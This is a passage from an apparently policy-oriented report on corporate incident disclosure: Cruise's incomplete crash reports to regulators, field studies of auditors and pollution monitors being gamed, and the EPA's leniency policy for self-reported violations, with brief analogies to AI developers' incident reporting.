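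The systems director played the video from his home computer, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it after the initial impact to take questions and never restarted it. When the conversation turned to how rescuers had kept the car still, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do was move with a pedestrian underneath. Nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved while the pedestrian was under it. Accounts differ on whether the systems director or a regulator made the remark first.

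| Agency | What Cruise said on 3 October | What Cruise showed that day | When the agency received a copy of the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A summary without the dragging | A video that cut out before the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | A summary without the dragging | Disputed. Most Cruise participants recalled the full video, with glitches. The DMV said the footage ended at the first stop. | 13 October |
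| CPUC, which regulates passenger services | A telephone summary without the dragging | Nothing. Cruise's caller said he offered the video, and the CPUC's analyst denied this in a sworn declaration. | 19 October |

At a fourth briefing, for San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, the video played properly, as many as six times. Officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. One employee who was seeing the footage for the first time compared the second movement to a "jolt of lightning". By relying on the video to show the dragging rather than stating it outright, Cruise had made disclosure depend on one man's internet connection and on whether officials noticed the movement.

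According to a colleague, one participant in the DMV meeting said afterwards, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise presented a longer video, but it had only six camera views and lacked the low front angles that showed the impact most clearly. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the full video the same day.

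### Three reports to NHTSA

NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that control steering and speed while a human supervises. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise sets out the rules in force in 2023. A company had to report a specified crash within one calendar day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day. If it later received significant new information, it had to update the report by the middle of the following month. The form required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

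| Report | What had happened by then | Cruise's narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | Engineers had shown senior leaders a chart of the second movement about two hours earlier. | Omitted the second movement and the dragging |
| 10 October (11 October according to NHTSA) | *Forbes* had reported the dragging on 6 October. | Repeated the first narrative and said there were no updates |
| 3 November | The DMV had suspended Cruise's permit, and NHTSA had opened an investigation. | Said the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward" |

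A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. He sent it for approval to colleagues, including the deputy general counsel and another lawyer, who had both attended the NHTSA briefing. The second lawyer had already told a colleague that the video cut out before the car moved again and that he expected NHTSA to have questions. The team changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody raised the dragging.

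A week later the paralegal asked colleagues for any news of the incident, and of the woman in particular. One replied that there was none, meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal thought he was answering both questions and filed the second report without a lawyer's review. Cruise described the dragging in the third report only after GM urged it to.

Some employees argued that the order required notice of a crash, not an account of what the car did afterwards, but that is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details". Cruise's better argument was that it had sent NHTSA the video about an hour before filing the first report. NHTSA had requested that video and discovered the omission by watching it. The agency could therefore learn the truth almost at once, but only if somebody watched the recording closely and compared it with the report. A regulator that handles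 many crashes needs written reports that identify the important facts, and access to the original recordings to check those reports. Developers of general-purpose AI also hold the original logs of the incidents they disclose.

Cruise later reviewed its earlier reports and added details about the automated system's role to four of them. Those four covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so the company's incomplete reporting extended beyond its most damaging incident.

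### Deception or poor leadership

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to government. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that GM also blamed poor leadership and hoped the admission would help get its cars back on the road.

The best evidence for this reading is that Cruise sent the video to NHTSA and played it repeatedly to city officials who could talk to the DMV. A company that wanted to hide the dragging would hardly have done that. The detection probability in the earlier inequality was close to one, so hiding the event made no financial sense. Some of the people giving the briefings also did not know about the dragging. The chief legal officer said he was still unaware of it when he left the DMV meeting.

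But this evidence concerns only the plan for the briefings. When that plan failed, several employees knew that the NHTSA video had cut out at the crucial point and that the agency had asked nothing about the dragging, yet they sent the file without pointing out what it contained. Employees also had a reason to hope that the DMV would not notice, because Cruise wanted to expand in San Francisco. The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices on 3 October for a meeting originally scheduled to discuss that expansion.

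In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission is stronger evidence than the conclusion of a law firm working for Cruise and GM. But Cruise made it in a settlement that avoided a trial, and the department's announcement does not identify an employee who decided to deceive NHTSA.

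Dan Luu, who published an annotated summary of the investigation, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. That would make a plot at Cruise less likely, but it also suggests that other companies might report crashes the same way. Employees who see a regulator as an opponent may deceive it without any plot, by answering its questions accurately and volunteering nothing.

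The evidence best supports a mixture of the two readings. Cruise knowingly withheld the dragging from the press. It probably did intend to show regulators the whole event, but some employees then kept quiet when they realised that the regulators might have missed the dragging. The first two written reports were misleading regardless of intent, so a regulator could punish the material omission if its rules did not require proof of intent.

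### The cost of the omission

The DMV acted first, suspending Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect on 24 October 2023. It did so on the grounds that the cars might not respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover, which hindered the department's ability to judge the danger. Cruise could still test cars with safety drivers. Within days the company stopped driverless operations in every city and recalled the software in 950 cars.

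In December 2023, the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for withholding information for 15 days and then publicly claiming to have shared it proactively. The company faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). In 2024, the commission approved a settlement of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days.

NHTSA's consent order of September 2024 imposed a separate civil penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete crash reports. For two years, Cruise also had to send regular reports on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures, and meet with the agency every quarter. NHTSA could extend the order for a third year.

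The criminal case ended in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and a $500,000 fine. Cruise also had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. The Justice Department credited Cruise for publishing its internal investigation, sharing privileged documents and parting ways with the employees responsible. Cruise had offered to cooperate only after learning of the government's investigation.

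FirstEnergy paid $28 million under its agreement over Davis-Besse, 56 times as much as Cruise. GM itself had forfeited $900 million in 2015 and accepted an independent monitor after failing to disclose a deadly defect, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. GM's case involved far greater harm, so the gap between its penalty and Cruise's does not reflect only how severely prosecutors treated the dishonesty.

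Cruise's three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million. The company also lost nearly all its management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). The penalties were probably smaller than the severance pay, since they come to less than $2,400 for each lost job. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash cannot account for the whole loss.

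The threat of losing a permit changes an operator's incentive to report. Suppose an honest report would cost the operator $20 million in delayed expansion, and being caught hiding the incident would cost the same $20 million plus a $2.1 million penalty. Reporting is then cheaper only if the operator puts the chance of discovery above 90%. If discovery would also bring a suspension costing a further $200 million, the threshold falls to about 9%.

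This calculation treats the whole suspension as a penalty for concealment, but the DMV's safety ground would have applied even if Cruise had described the dragging immediately. As with the suspension of pathogen research at Texas A&M, the threat works best if prompt disclosure makes the suspension narrower or shorter. The DMV's order did not separate the two grounds in this way, although it required Cruise to explain why it had not initially shared complete data.

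The suspension came 22 days after the crash, while the federal penalties took about a year. A manager deciding what to tell a regulator is more likely to weigh the loss of next month's business than a modest fine a year later. But suspending a permit quickly means acting before all the facts are clear, and many of the employees who lose their jobs will have had no part in the reports.

### A longer deadline and Tesla's late reports

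NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes and no longer have to file a separate ten-day update. They report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly if property damage exceeds $1,000. A crash involving a driver-assistance system is no longer reportable just because a vehicle had to be towed away.

A longer deadline gives companies time to establish the facts and may prevent some honest mistakes. It would not have fixed Cruise's first report, which the company filed nearly 11 hours after its systems director had warned colleagues about the dragging. The change also removes an early chance to correct a bad report, though Cruise did not use that chance.

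Two months later NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, whose driver-assistance systems fall under the same order. The agency had found that Tesla reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, although most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla had submitted many of them in a single batch. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA wanted to find out the cause and extent of the delays, and whether any reports were still missing or incomplete.

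The late reports are evidence of delay, but not yet of concealment. If faulty data collection was the cause, the delays should cluster in the period when the system was failing and affect minor and serious crashes alike. If the most damaging crashes tended to be reported last, faulty data collection would be a harder explanation to support. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company has notice of a crash, so NHTSA needs Tesla's internal records to determine when it learned of each one.

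## Field studies of auditors, inspections and automatic monitors

Tesla's late crash reports alone do not show whether the company was slow or secretive, and researchers face the same difficulty when they study whole industries. Case histories cannot establish which powers and penalties generally reduce concealment, because they cover only operators who were eventually caught. A better method is to compare many operators, some under a strict regime and some under a lax one. The number of violations they report is the easiest measure to compare, but it depends on both their conduct and their honesty.

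Suppose the companies in an industry commit 100 violations a year and report 60 of them. The regulator doubles its fines, and the next year they report 45. The fines may have worked, with companies still reporting 60% of their violations and the true number down to 75, or companies may still be committing 100 and hiding 55 instead of 40. The number of reports alone can't show which happened. The second possibility is a concern because, in the inequality from the first section, a larger fine for the incident itself raises *r*, the cost of reporting it. A rise in reports can also be misread, because a reform that makes companies more honest can increase reported violations while their conduct is improving.

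To distinguish an operator's conduct from the honesty of its reports, a study needs a measurement that the operator does not control. Researchers have repeated operators' measurements without warning, watched polluted areas by satellite, and compared readings from before and after an automatic monitor replaced an official. Others have relied on inspectors' findings or insurance claims. Most of this work concerns pollution and injuries, which leave evidence outside the operator's files, so it is less informative about incidents that do not, such as a missing vial.

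### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Since 1996, the industrial state of Gujarat in western India has required certain highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. On paper, the board could decertify an auditor that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

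Low audit prices were evidence that the safeguards were not working. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and both plants and auditors said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the samples they reported. A plant that disliked its results could also hire a different auditor the next year, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. An AI developer that chose and paid its own auditor would create the same conflict of interest.

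The researchers and the board changed these incentives in a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered all 473 plants required to submit private audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
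| Who paid | The plant, 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew about | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings unannounced, typically about ten days later |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

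Because auditors visit many plants, even a 20% rate of back-checks is likely to reach one that invents readings repeatedly. If an auditor invented readings at ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, there would be an 89% chance that the colleges repeated at least one of those readings.

The researchers also needed back-checks at plants in the comparison group to measure how much auditors lied under the old rules. Near the end of the second year, they had the colleges back-check a sample of those plants. They did not warn the auditors or give the results to the board.

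At these plants, 93% of the auditors' readings for particles from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit, and 73% were just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. The auditors seem to have chosen figures low enough to pass but high enough to look plausible. They even reported readings just below the limit for some plants that were much cleaner, perhaps because inventing a reading cost less than taking one. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

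Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some dishonesty probably remained, since 39% of the particle readings still lay just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement was not simply a result of better firms joining the scheme.

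### What honest audits did to pollution

About six months after the last audits, independent teams measured pollution in both groups. To combine pollutants recorded in different units, researchers used standard deviations, which measure how widely readings vary. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. If this pollutant fell by the average for water pollution, the reduction was about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

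The estimate of the fall in pollution is less certain than the finding about false reports. Part of the estimated fall came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. They also could not distinguish the change in air pollution from zero.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which still exceeded it. The board's penalties may explain why the other plants did not cut pollution. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so it had little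 reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the reforms depended on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the extra money from a generous fee and continue to invent readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

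Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus worked. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through the previous year, though something else could have changed at the same time. The higher fee alone was probably not enough to make honest auditing profitable. It paid auditors 21,000 rupees more than the average price under the old rules, but a proper audit cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than a faked one.

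The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300. They warn that these figures are far from definitive and that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over time. In a given year, about 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit, and some evidence suggests that especially dirty plants opted out. Back-checks test only the honesty of submitted reports, so a regulator also has to pursue operators that submit none.

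### Why twice the inspections achieved little

The same four economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, to test whether government inspectors would have more effect if they came more often. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the randomised-trial research centre J-PAL, the experiment covered 960 highly polluting plants, and the researchers randomly chose 481 of them for extra inspections. Each chosen plant would get at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. These plants received more than twice as many inspections as the comparison group.

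Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they found that the board issued more citations to the inspected plants but did not find additional extreme polluters or impose more of its costly penalties. Average emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

The main explanation is that the board already chose its targets carefully, whereas the researchers assigned the extra inspections at random. Without the extra inspections, the board inspected half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times a year. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the board targets reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. By that estimate, a regulator that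 doubled its inspections by adding random ones would increase their total effect by about a third.

According to the 2014 version, the average visit also cost a plant about half as much in penalties and required improvements in the group with extra inspections as in the comparison group. The extra inspections made a visit more likely, but for most plants they did not greatly raise the chance of a severe penalty. In the earlier inequality, *p* matters only because it is multiplied by a sanction, so a plant whose likely sanction is a warning letter can tolerate many visits.

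Regulators still have reason to inspect at random, because they can target only the operators they suspect, and their suspicions may rest on information the operators supplied, as the CDC's inspection plan at Texas A&M did. Even in Gujarat, where targeting worked better than chance, the researchers judged that the board had poor information about pollution and estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator could direct most visits at likely violators and make a smaller share at random to check whether operators that appear clean really are.

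### Chinese readings before and after automation

In India the researchers checked the auditors' figures with a second measurement, whereas China changed who produced the figures. In VoxDev's development economics podcast *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), the economist Guojun He explains that China's central government set air pollution targets for local governments and rewarded them for meeting those targets, but the local governments reported their own results. Officials therefore gained from reporting low readings. China later automated the monitors, with different cities switching on different days.

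Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the dates when cities switched on new monitors to estimate how far the earlier pollution figures had been too low. Switching on a monitor should not change the amount of pollution in the air, so if the reported amount jumps that day, the old reports were probably wrong. The researchers ran 654 separate regression discontinuity analyses, which compare readings just before a cut-off with readings just after it. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles no more than 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

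Reported pollution rose in more than 70% of the cities, and the increase was statistically significant in 33, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study. The average rise was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. The results suggest that manipulation was widespread.

Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities, which would be hard to explain if the new equipment just read higher than the old. A study of a single city could not easily rule out that explanation. Under-reporting was also greater where the air had been dirtier before the change and officials had more to hide.

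The false readings affected the public as well as the central government. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that people had been buying too little protection because they believed the old figures.

Researchers can also test official readings by comparing them with readings from monitors run by someone else. In *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021), Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann found statistically significant differences between stations run by local governments and stations run by US embassies and consulates in five large cities. A difference alone does not show which station is wrong, since two stations in one city sample different air. The automation study largely avoids this problem because it compares each city's readings with its own readings from a few days earlier.

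### American air on days without monitoring

Automatic monitors make readings harder to alter, but people can still choose when a monitor runs, or reduce pollution only while it is running. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors operated by state and local agencies to decide whether each county meets national limits on particle pollution. A county that fails must impose stricter rules on its factories, and can lose federal highway money if it keeps failing. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a monitoring site would cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran every sixth day. The EPA allowed many sites to run every sixth day and published the dates on its website before each year began.

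Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so the schedule should have made no difference to the air. But particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual one between weekdays and weekends.

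Zou checked this result in places where nobody had a reason to behave strategically. He found no gap around monitors that ran every day. He also followed 490 sites after monitors that ran every sixth day had closed, comparing the days that would have been monitored with the others. The gap had been about 2.1% while those monitors operated, and it disappeared after they closed. Pollution rose on the former monitoring days and stayed much the same on the others. This suggests that somebody had been reducing pollution on monitored days, not just moving it to the days in between.

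The gap was much larger when a county was in danger of breaking the annual limit for fine particles, then 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's average had been above that limit, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If ground-level pollution varies in the same proportion as the satellite readings, a 7% gap could hide a violation. A county that recorded exactly 15 micrograms on monitored days, with pollution 7% higher on the other five days in each cycle, would have a true average of about 15.9.

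Zou thinks local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions, because factories would find it hard to coordinate by themselves and seldom have the previous month's readings. Many local governments issue advisories that urge people to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. In records from 346 areas, they were about 10% more likely to issue an advisory on a day when the monitors were running. Issuing an advisory on a monitored day is legal, and the cleaner air benefits the public, but the EPA still gets a misleading picture of air quality on the other days.

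### The EPA's follow-up in 2025

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) repeated the analysis with data from 2014 to 2020. It also found more pollution when certain monitors were off, but the pattern differed from Zou's.

| How often the monitor was due to run | Extra pollution on unmonitored days, 2001–2013 (Zou) | Extra pollution when the monitor was off, 2014–2020 (EPA Office of Inspector General) |
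|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
| Every third day | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant | About 9% |
| Every day | No gap found | About 4% |

The studies cover different years and use different measurements. Zou used only satellite data, while the inspector general's estimates combined satellite data with weather records and readings from ground monitors. Turning off a monitor might itself change an estimate that relies partly on monitor readings, so the 9% figure needs more caution than Zou's. Together the studies give good reason to suspect that the official data miss some pollution, but they do not establish how much or which schedule is easiest to exploit.

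The inspector general also examined sites individually and found that 151 of 423 intermittent sites (36%) had worse air on average when the monitor was off, compared with only 22 of 609 daily sites (4%). Some sites had better air when the monitor was off. Of the sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 18% would have changed from meeting the national standard to breaking it if the EPA had accounted for the gap. The inspector general stressed that the results did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site.

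A daily air monitor that stops recording on a high-pollution day may have broken down, or someone may have switched it off. An earlier EPA analysis found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were off disproportionately often on high-pollution days, but this finding does not distinguish between the two explanations. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) test whether monitors tend to shut down when the local government expects bad air, which would make chance breakdowns a less convincing explanation.

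In response to the inspector general, the EPA agreed to stop publishing the intermittent schedule and to give it only to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories. This may prevent factories from planning around the schedule if the agencies keep the dates secret, which Southern Water's staff failed to do. It does not stop the agencies themselves from acting strategically, and Zou's evidence on advisories suggests that local governments do so. The EPA also agreed to screen sites regularly against alternative measurements, which could reveal a gap regardless of who caused it.

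Daily monitoring would remove the predictable gaps but cost roughly twice as much per site. Choosing the days at random would be cheaper and would deny polluters advance notice, as the FDA's unannounced inspections in India did, without requiring more samples. However, random dates are harder to administer, which is partly why the EPA originally chose a fixed cycle.

Continuous monitoring can also fail if the polluter sees the readings too soon. In 2017 the Texas environmental regulator gave a company data from a nearby air monitor at five-minute intervals. The company allegedly used the data to change its emissions so that the monitor detected less, according to a news report that the EPA Office of Inspector General cites. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants the same kind of access and withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

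### Workplace inspections and injuries

Random inspections had more effect in California than in Gujarat. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspection targets at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or firm survival.

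The injury figures came from the workers' compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*. Employers have less control over these records than over their own accident logs, because injured workers want their medical bills paid. Some employers may still discourage claims. The true fall in injuries would be smaller than 9% if inspections led employers to discourage claims more often, and larger if inspections led them to keep better records. Expensive injuries are usually the hardest to hide, so the fall in costs makes it less likely that employers were merely suppressing claims.

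The results may differ from those in Gujarat because the Californian employers gained more from complying. A firm that fits a guard to a dangerous machine may save money on compensation, and an inspector might alert it to a hazard it had overlooked. A textile plant that treats its wastewater pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people downstream. The comparisons also differ, since the Californian study compared an inspection with no inspection and the Indian one added visits to an existing programme.

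Regulators that use injury figures to choose where to inspect need to consider who supplied the figures. The US federal workplace safety agency has run a programme that sends inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Accurate figures direct inspectors to dangerous workplaces. But if the rates come from employers' own records, an employer can avoid inspection by leaving injuries out, while an honest employer with the same number of accidents is inspected.

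### Fines and publicity

A penalty may also deter operators that only hear about it. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. They estimated that one additional fine reduced the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year. The effect on other mills in the state was almost as strong as on the fined mill. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Mills apparently saw a neighbour's fine as a sign that the regulator had become stricter, which would raise their estimate of the likely sanction in the inequality.

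However, the mills in this study measured their own discharges and sent the results to the regulator, so some of the two-thirds fall in reported violations could be due to new misreporting. Mills that falsify these reports risk criminal charges, so lying is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but the study had no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks to measure how much it explains. Regulators also did not impose the fines at random. A state might fine a mill while tightening enforcement in other ways, and the study would then attribute the effects of both to the fine.

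The economist Matthew Johnson, who also worked on the California study, dealt with both problems in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). From 2009 the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a certain amount. Johnson compared the effects of cases just above and just below this cut-off, which involved about equally serious violations, but only those above it normally received a press release. After a release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He estimated that the same improvement would have required 210 additional inspections.

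Inspectors recorded those violations, so underreporting by employers cannot explain the fall. Employers could have become better at hiding hazards from inspectors, but Johnson also found fewer injuries, which safer workplaces would explain better. A press release costs far less than 210 inspections, although it requires at least one inspection to report on.

Johnson's result concerns violations that the agency discovered, and publicity could have a different effect on incidents that operators report themselves. Bad publicity is part of *r*, so a regulator that publicizes honest reports as much as discovered violations raises the cost of reporting. In the first section's $2 million example, with a one in ten chance of detection, adding $1 million of bad publicity to *r* would raise the required concealment penalty from $18 million to $27 million. A regulator could limit this effect by reserving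 its harshest publicity for operators it catches hiding incidents.

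## Leniency for firms that report and rewards for insiders

Keeping honest reports out of the news helps limit *r*, what an operator loses by reporting. Leniency, a reduced or waived penalty for an operator that reports promptly and cooperates, lowers *r* directly. A regulator can also raise *p*, the chance of discovery, by encouraging insiders to report incidents that their company does not.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

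The EPA has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations since 1995. Businesses had demanded protection after cases such as that of Coors, which faced fines for emissions it had discovered and disclosed itself. Many states offered more protection than the EPA, by keeping companies' environmental audits out of court or by granting immunity for disclosed violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, cite an August 2001 EPA list of 26 such states. The EPA called these laws "secrecy and amnesty" policies and threatened to take regulatory authority away from states that adopted them.

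The EPA's own version, the Audit Policy, divides a fine into two parts. The "gravity" part reflects how serious the violation was, and the "economic benefit" part takes back what the company gained by not complying. According to the EPA, a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part, although the agency may still collect the economic benefit. The EPA also agrees not to recommend criminal prosecution. The conditions are as follows:

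- The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system. (If it meets every condition except this one, the EPA waives 75% of the gravity part.)
- The law did not already require the monitoring or audit that revealed the violation.
- The company told the EPA in writing within 21 days, or sooner if the law required it.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation, either independently or through a tip.
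- It corrects the violation, in most cases within 60 days.
- It takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
- The facility has not had the same or a closely related violation in the past three years, and the violation is not part of a pattern at the company's facilities over the past five.
- The violation did not cause serious actual harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or breach an existing order or agreement.
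- The company cooperates.

The 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. Managers therefore can't extend the deadline by leaving a technician's report unread.

The Audit Policy's current text dates from 2000, and the policy remains in force in 2026. In a December 2025 memo, the EPA's acting enforcement chief told staff to put "compliance first" and promoted the Audit Policy as one of the main ways to do so, according to Butler Snow's *EPA's "Compliance First" Orientation Offers Opportunity For Regulated Entities* (2026). The memo also suspended the use of third-party audits and advanced monitoring in settlements, as Mondaq's *EPA Enforcement In 2026 Expected To Be Heavily Influenced By Pritzlaff Memo* explains. The EPA is therefore promoting leniency while giving up some of its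 means of detecting violations by companies that settle.

It is too early to tell how the memo has affected disclosure. In fiscal 2025, which ended before the memo, the EPA received 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities, according to its annual enforcement report (EPA, 2026). That is close to the figure of about 545 disclosures a year that the law firm Winston & Strawn reported in *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018). The EPA also concluded 2,127 civil cases, its highest number in nine years, but concluded cases reflect detection in earlier years. *Analysis Shows EPA’s Enforcement Claims Are Misleading* (2026), by the research group Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, found that 87% of the air pollution cases closed in 2025 had begun before the current administration took office.

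### Why companies disclose mostly minor violations

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under the policy with more than 20,000 that the EPA pursued through ordinary enforcement, using case files from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17% of the others. Before any reduction for disclosure, the average fine was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's administrative cases and $527,236 in its court cases.

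A few companies with very long lists of violations influenced these figures. The telephone company GTE, for instance, disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities, of which 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, more than 70% still concerned reporting.

Companies that disclose violations under the Audit Policy most often report breaches of a law that requires them to tell local authorities which hazardous chemicals they hold. The policy has therefore led to many corrections of missing stock information but few admissions of pollution. The missing information can still matter, because emergency crews use it to prepare for spills.

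The way the EPA reduces fines may explain this. Suppose that the full fine is *F* and that gravity makes up a fraction *x* of it. A company that discloses pays only the economic benefit, *F*(1 − *x*). If it stays silent, it expects to pay *pF*. Disclosure is cheaper when

*F*(1 − *x*) < *pF*, or *x* > 1 − *p*.

Whether disclosure saves a firm money depends on the composition of the fine, not its size. GTE had saved $52,264 by not filing its notices, while the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Disclosure was therefore worthwhile for GTE if it put its chance of being caught above about 2%. If a factory has put off buying expensive pollution equipment and avoided costs make up half its fine, disclosure is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught exceeds 50%.

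Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest other reasons. Reporting failures may be cheaper to find than leaks, and a company that admits to pollution may face private lawsuits. Some companies might also be using minor disclosures as a distraction, as their earlier article predicted. Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test these explanations with their data. The policy's conditions must also explain part of the pattern, since they exclude violations that cause serious harm. They also exclude violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring, which is how a plant would discover many breaches of its emission limits.

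Companies may also doubt that they will get the leniency on offer. The Audit Policy is guidance and gives a company no enforceable right to a lower fine. The US Justice Department has its own policy of crediting timely disclosure. *What the Enforcement Record Says About ‘Timely’ Disclosure* (Gaskin, 2026) reviewed nearly two dozen enforcement actions and concluded that this credit may be less certain than the department suggests.

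### Whether inspections prompt disclosure

If leniency works because companies fear discovery, they should disclose more often after recent attention from a regulator. Short and Toffel (2008) tested this in *Coerced Confessions*, a study of facilities that used the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently experienced one of several enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Inspections might increase disclosure by frightening managers or by teaching them what the rules require, and the result fits both explanations.

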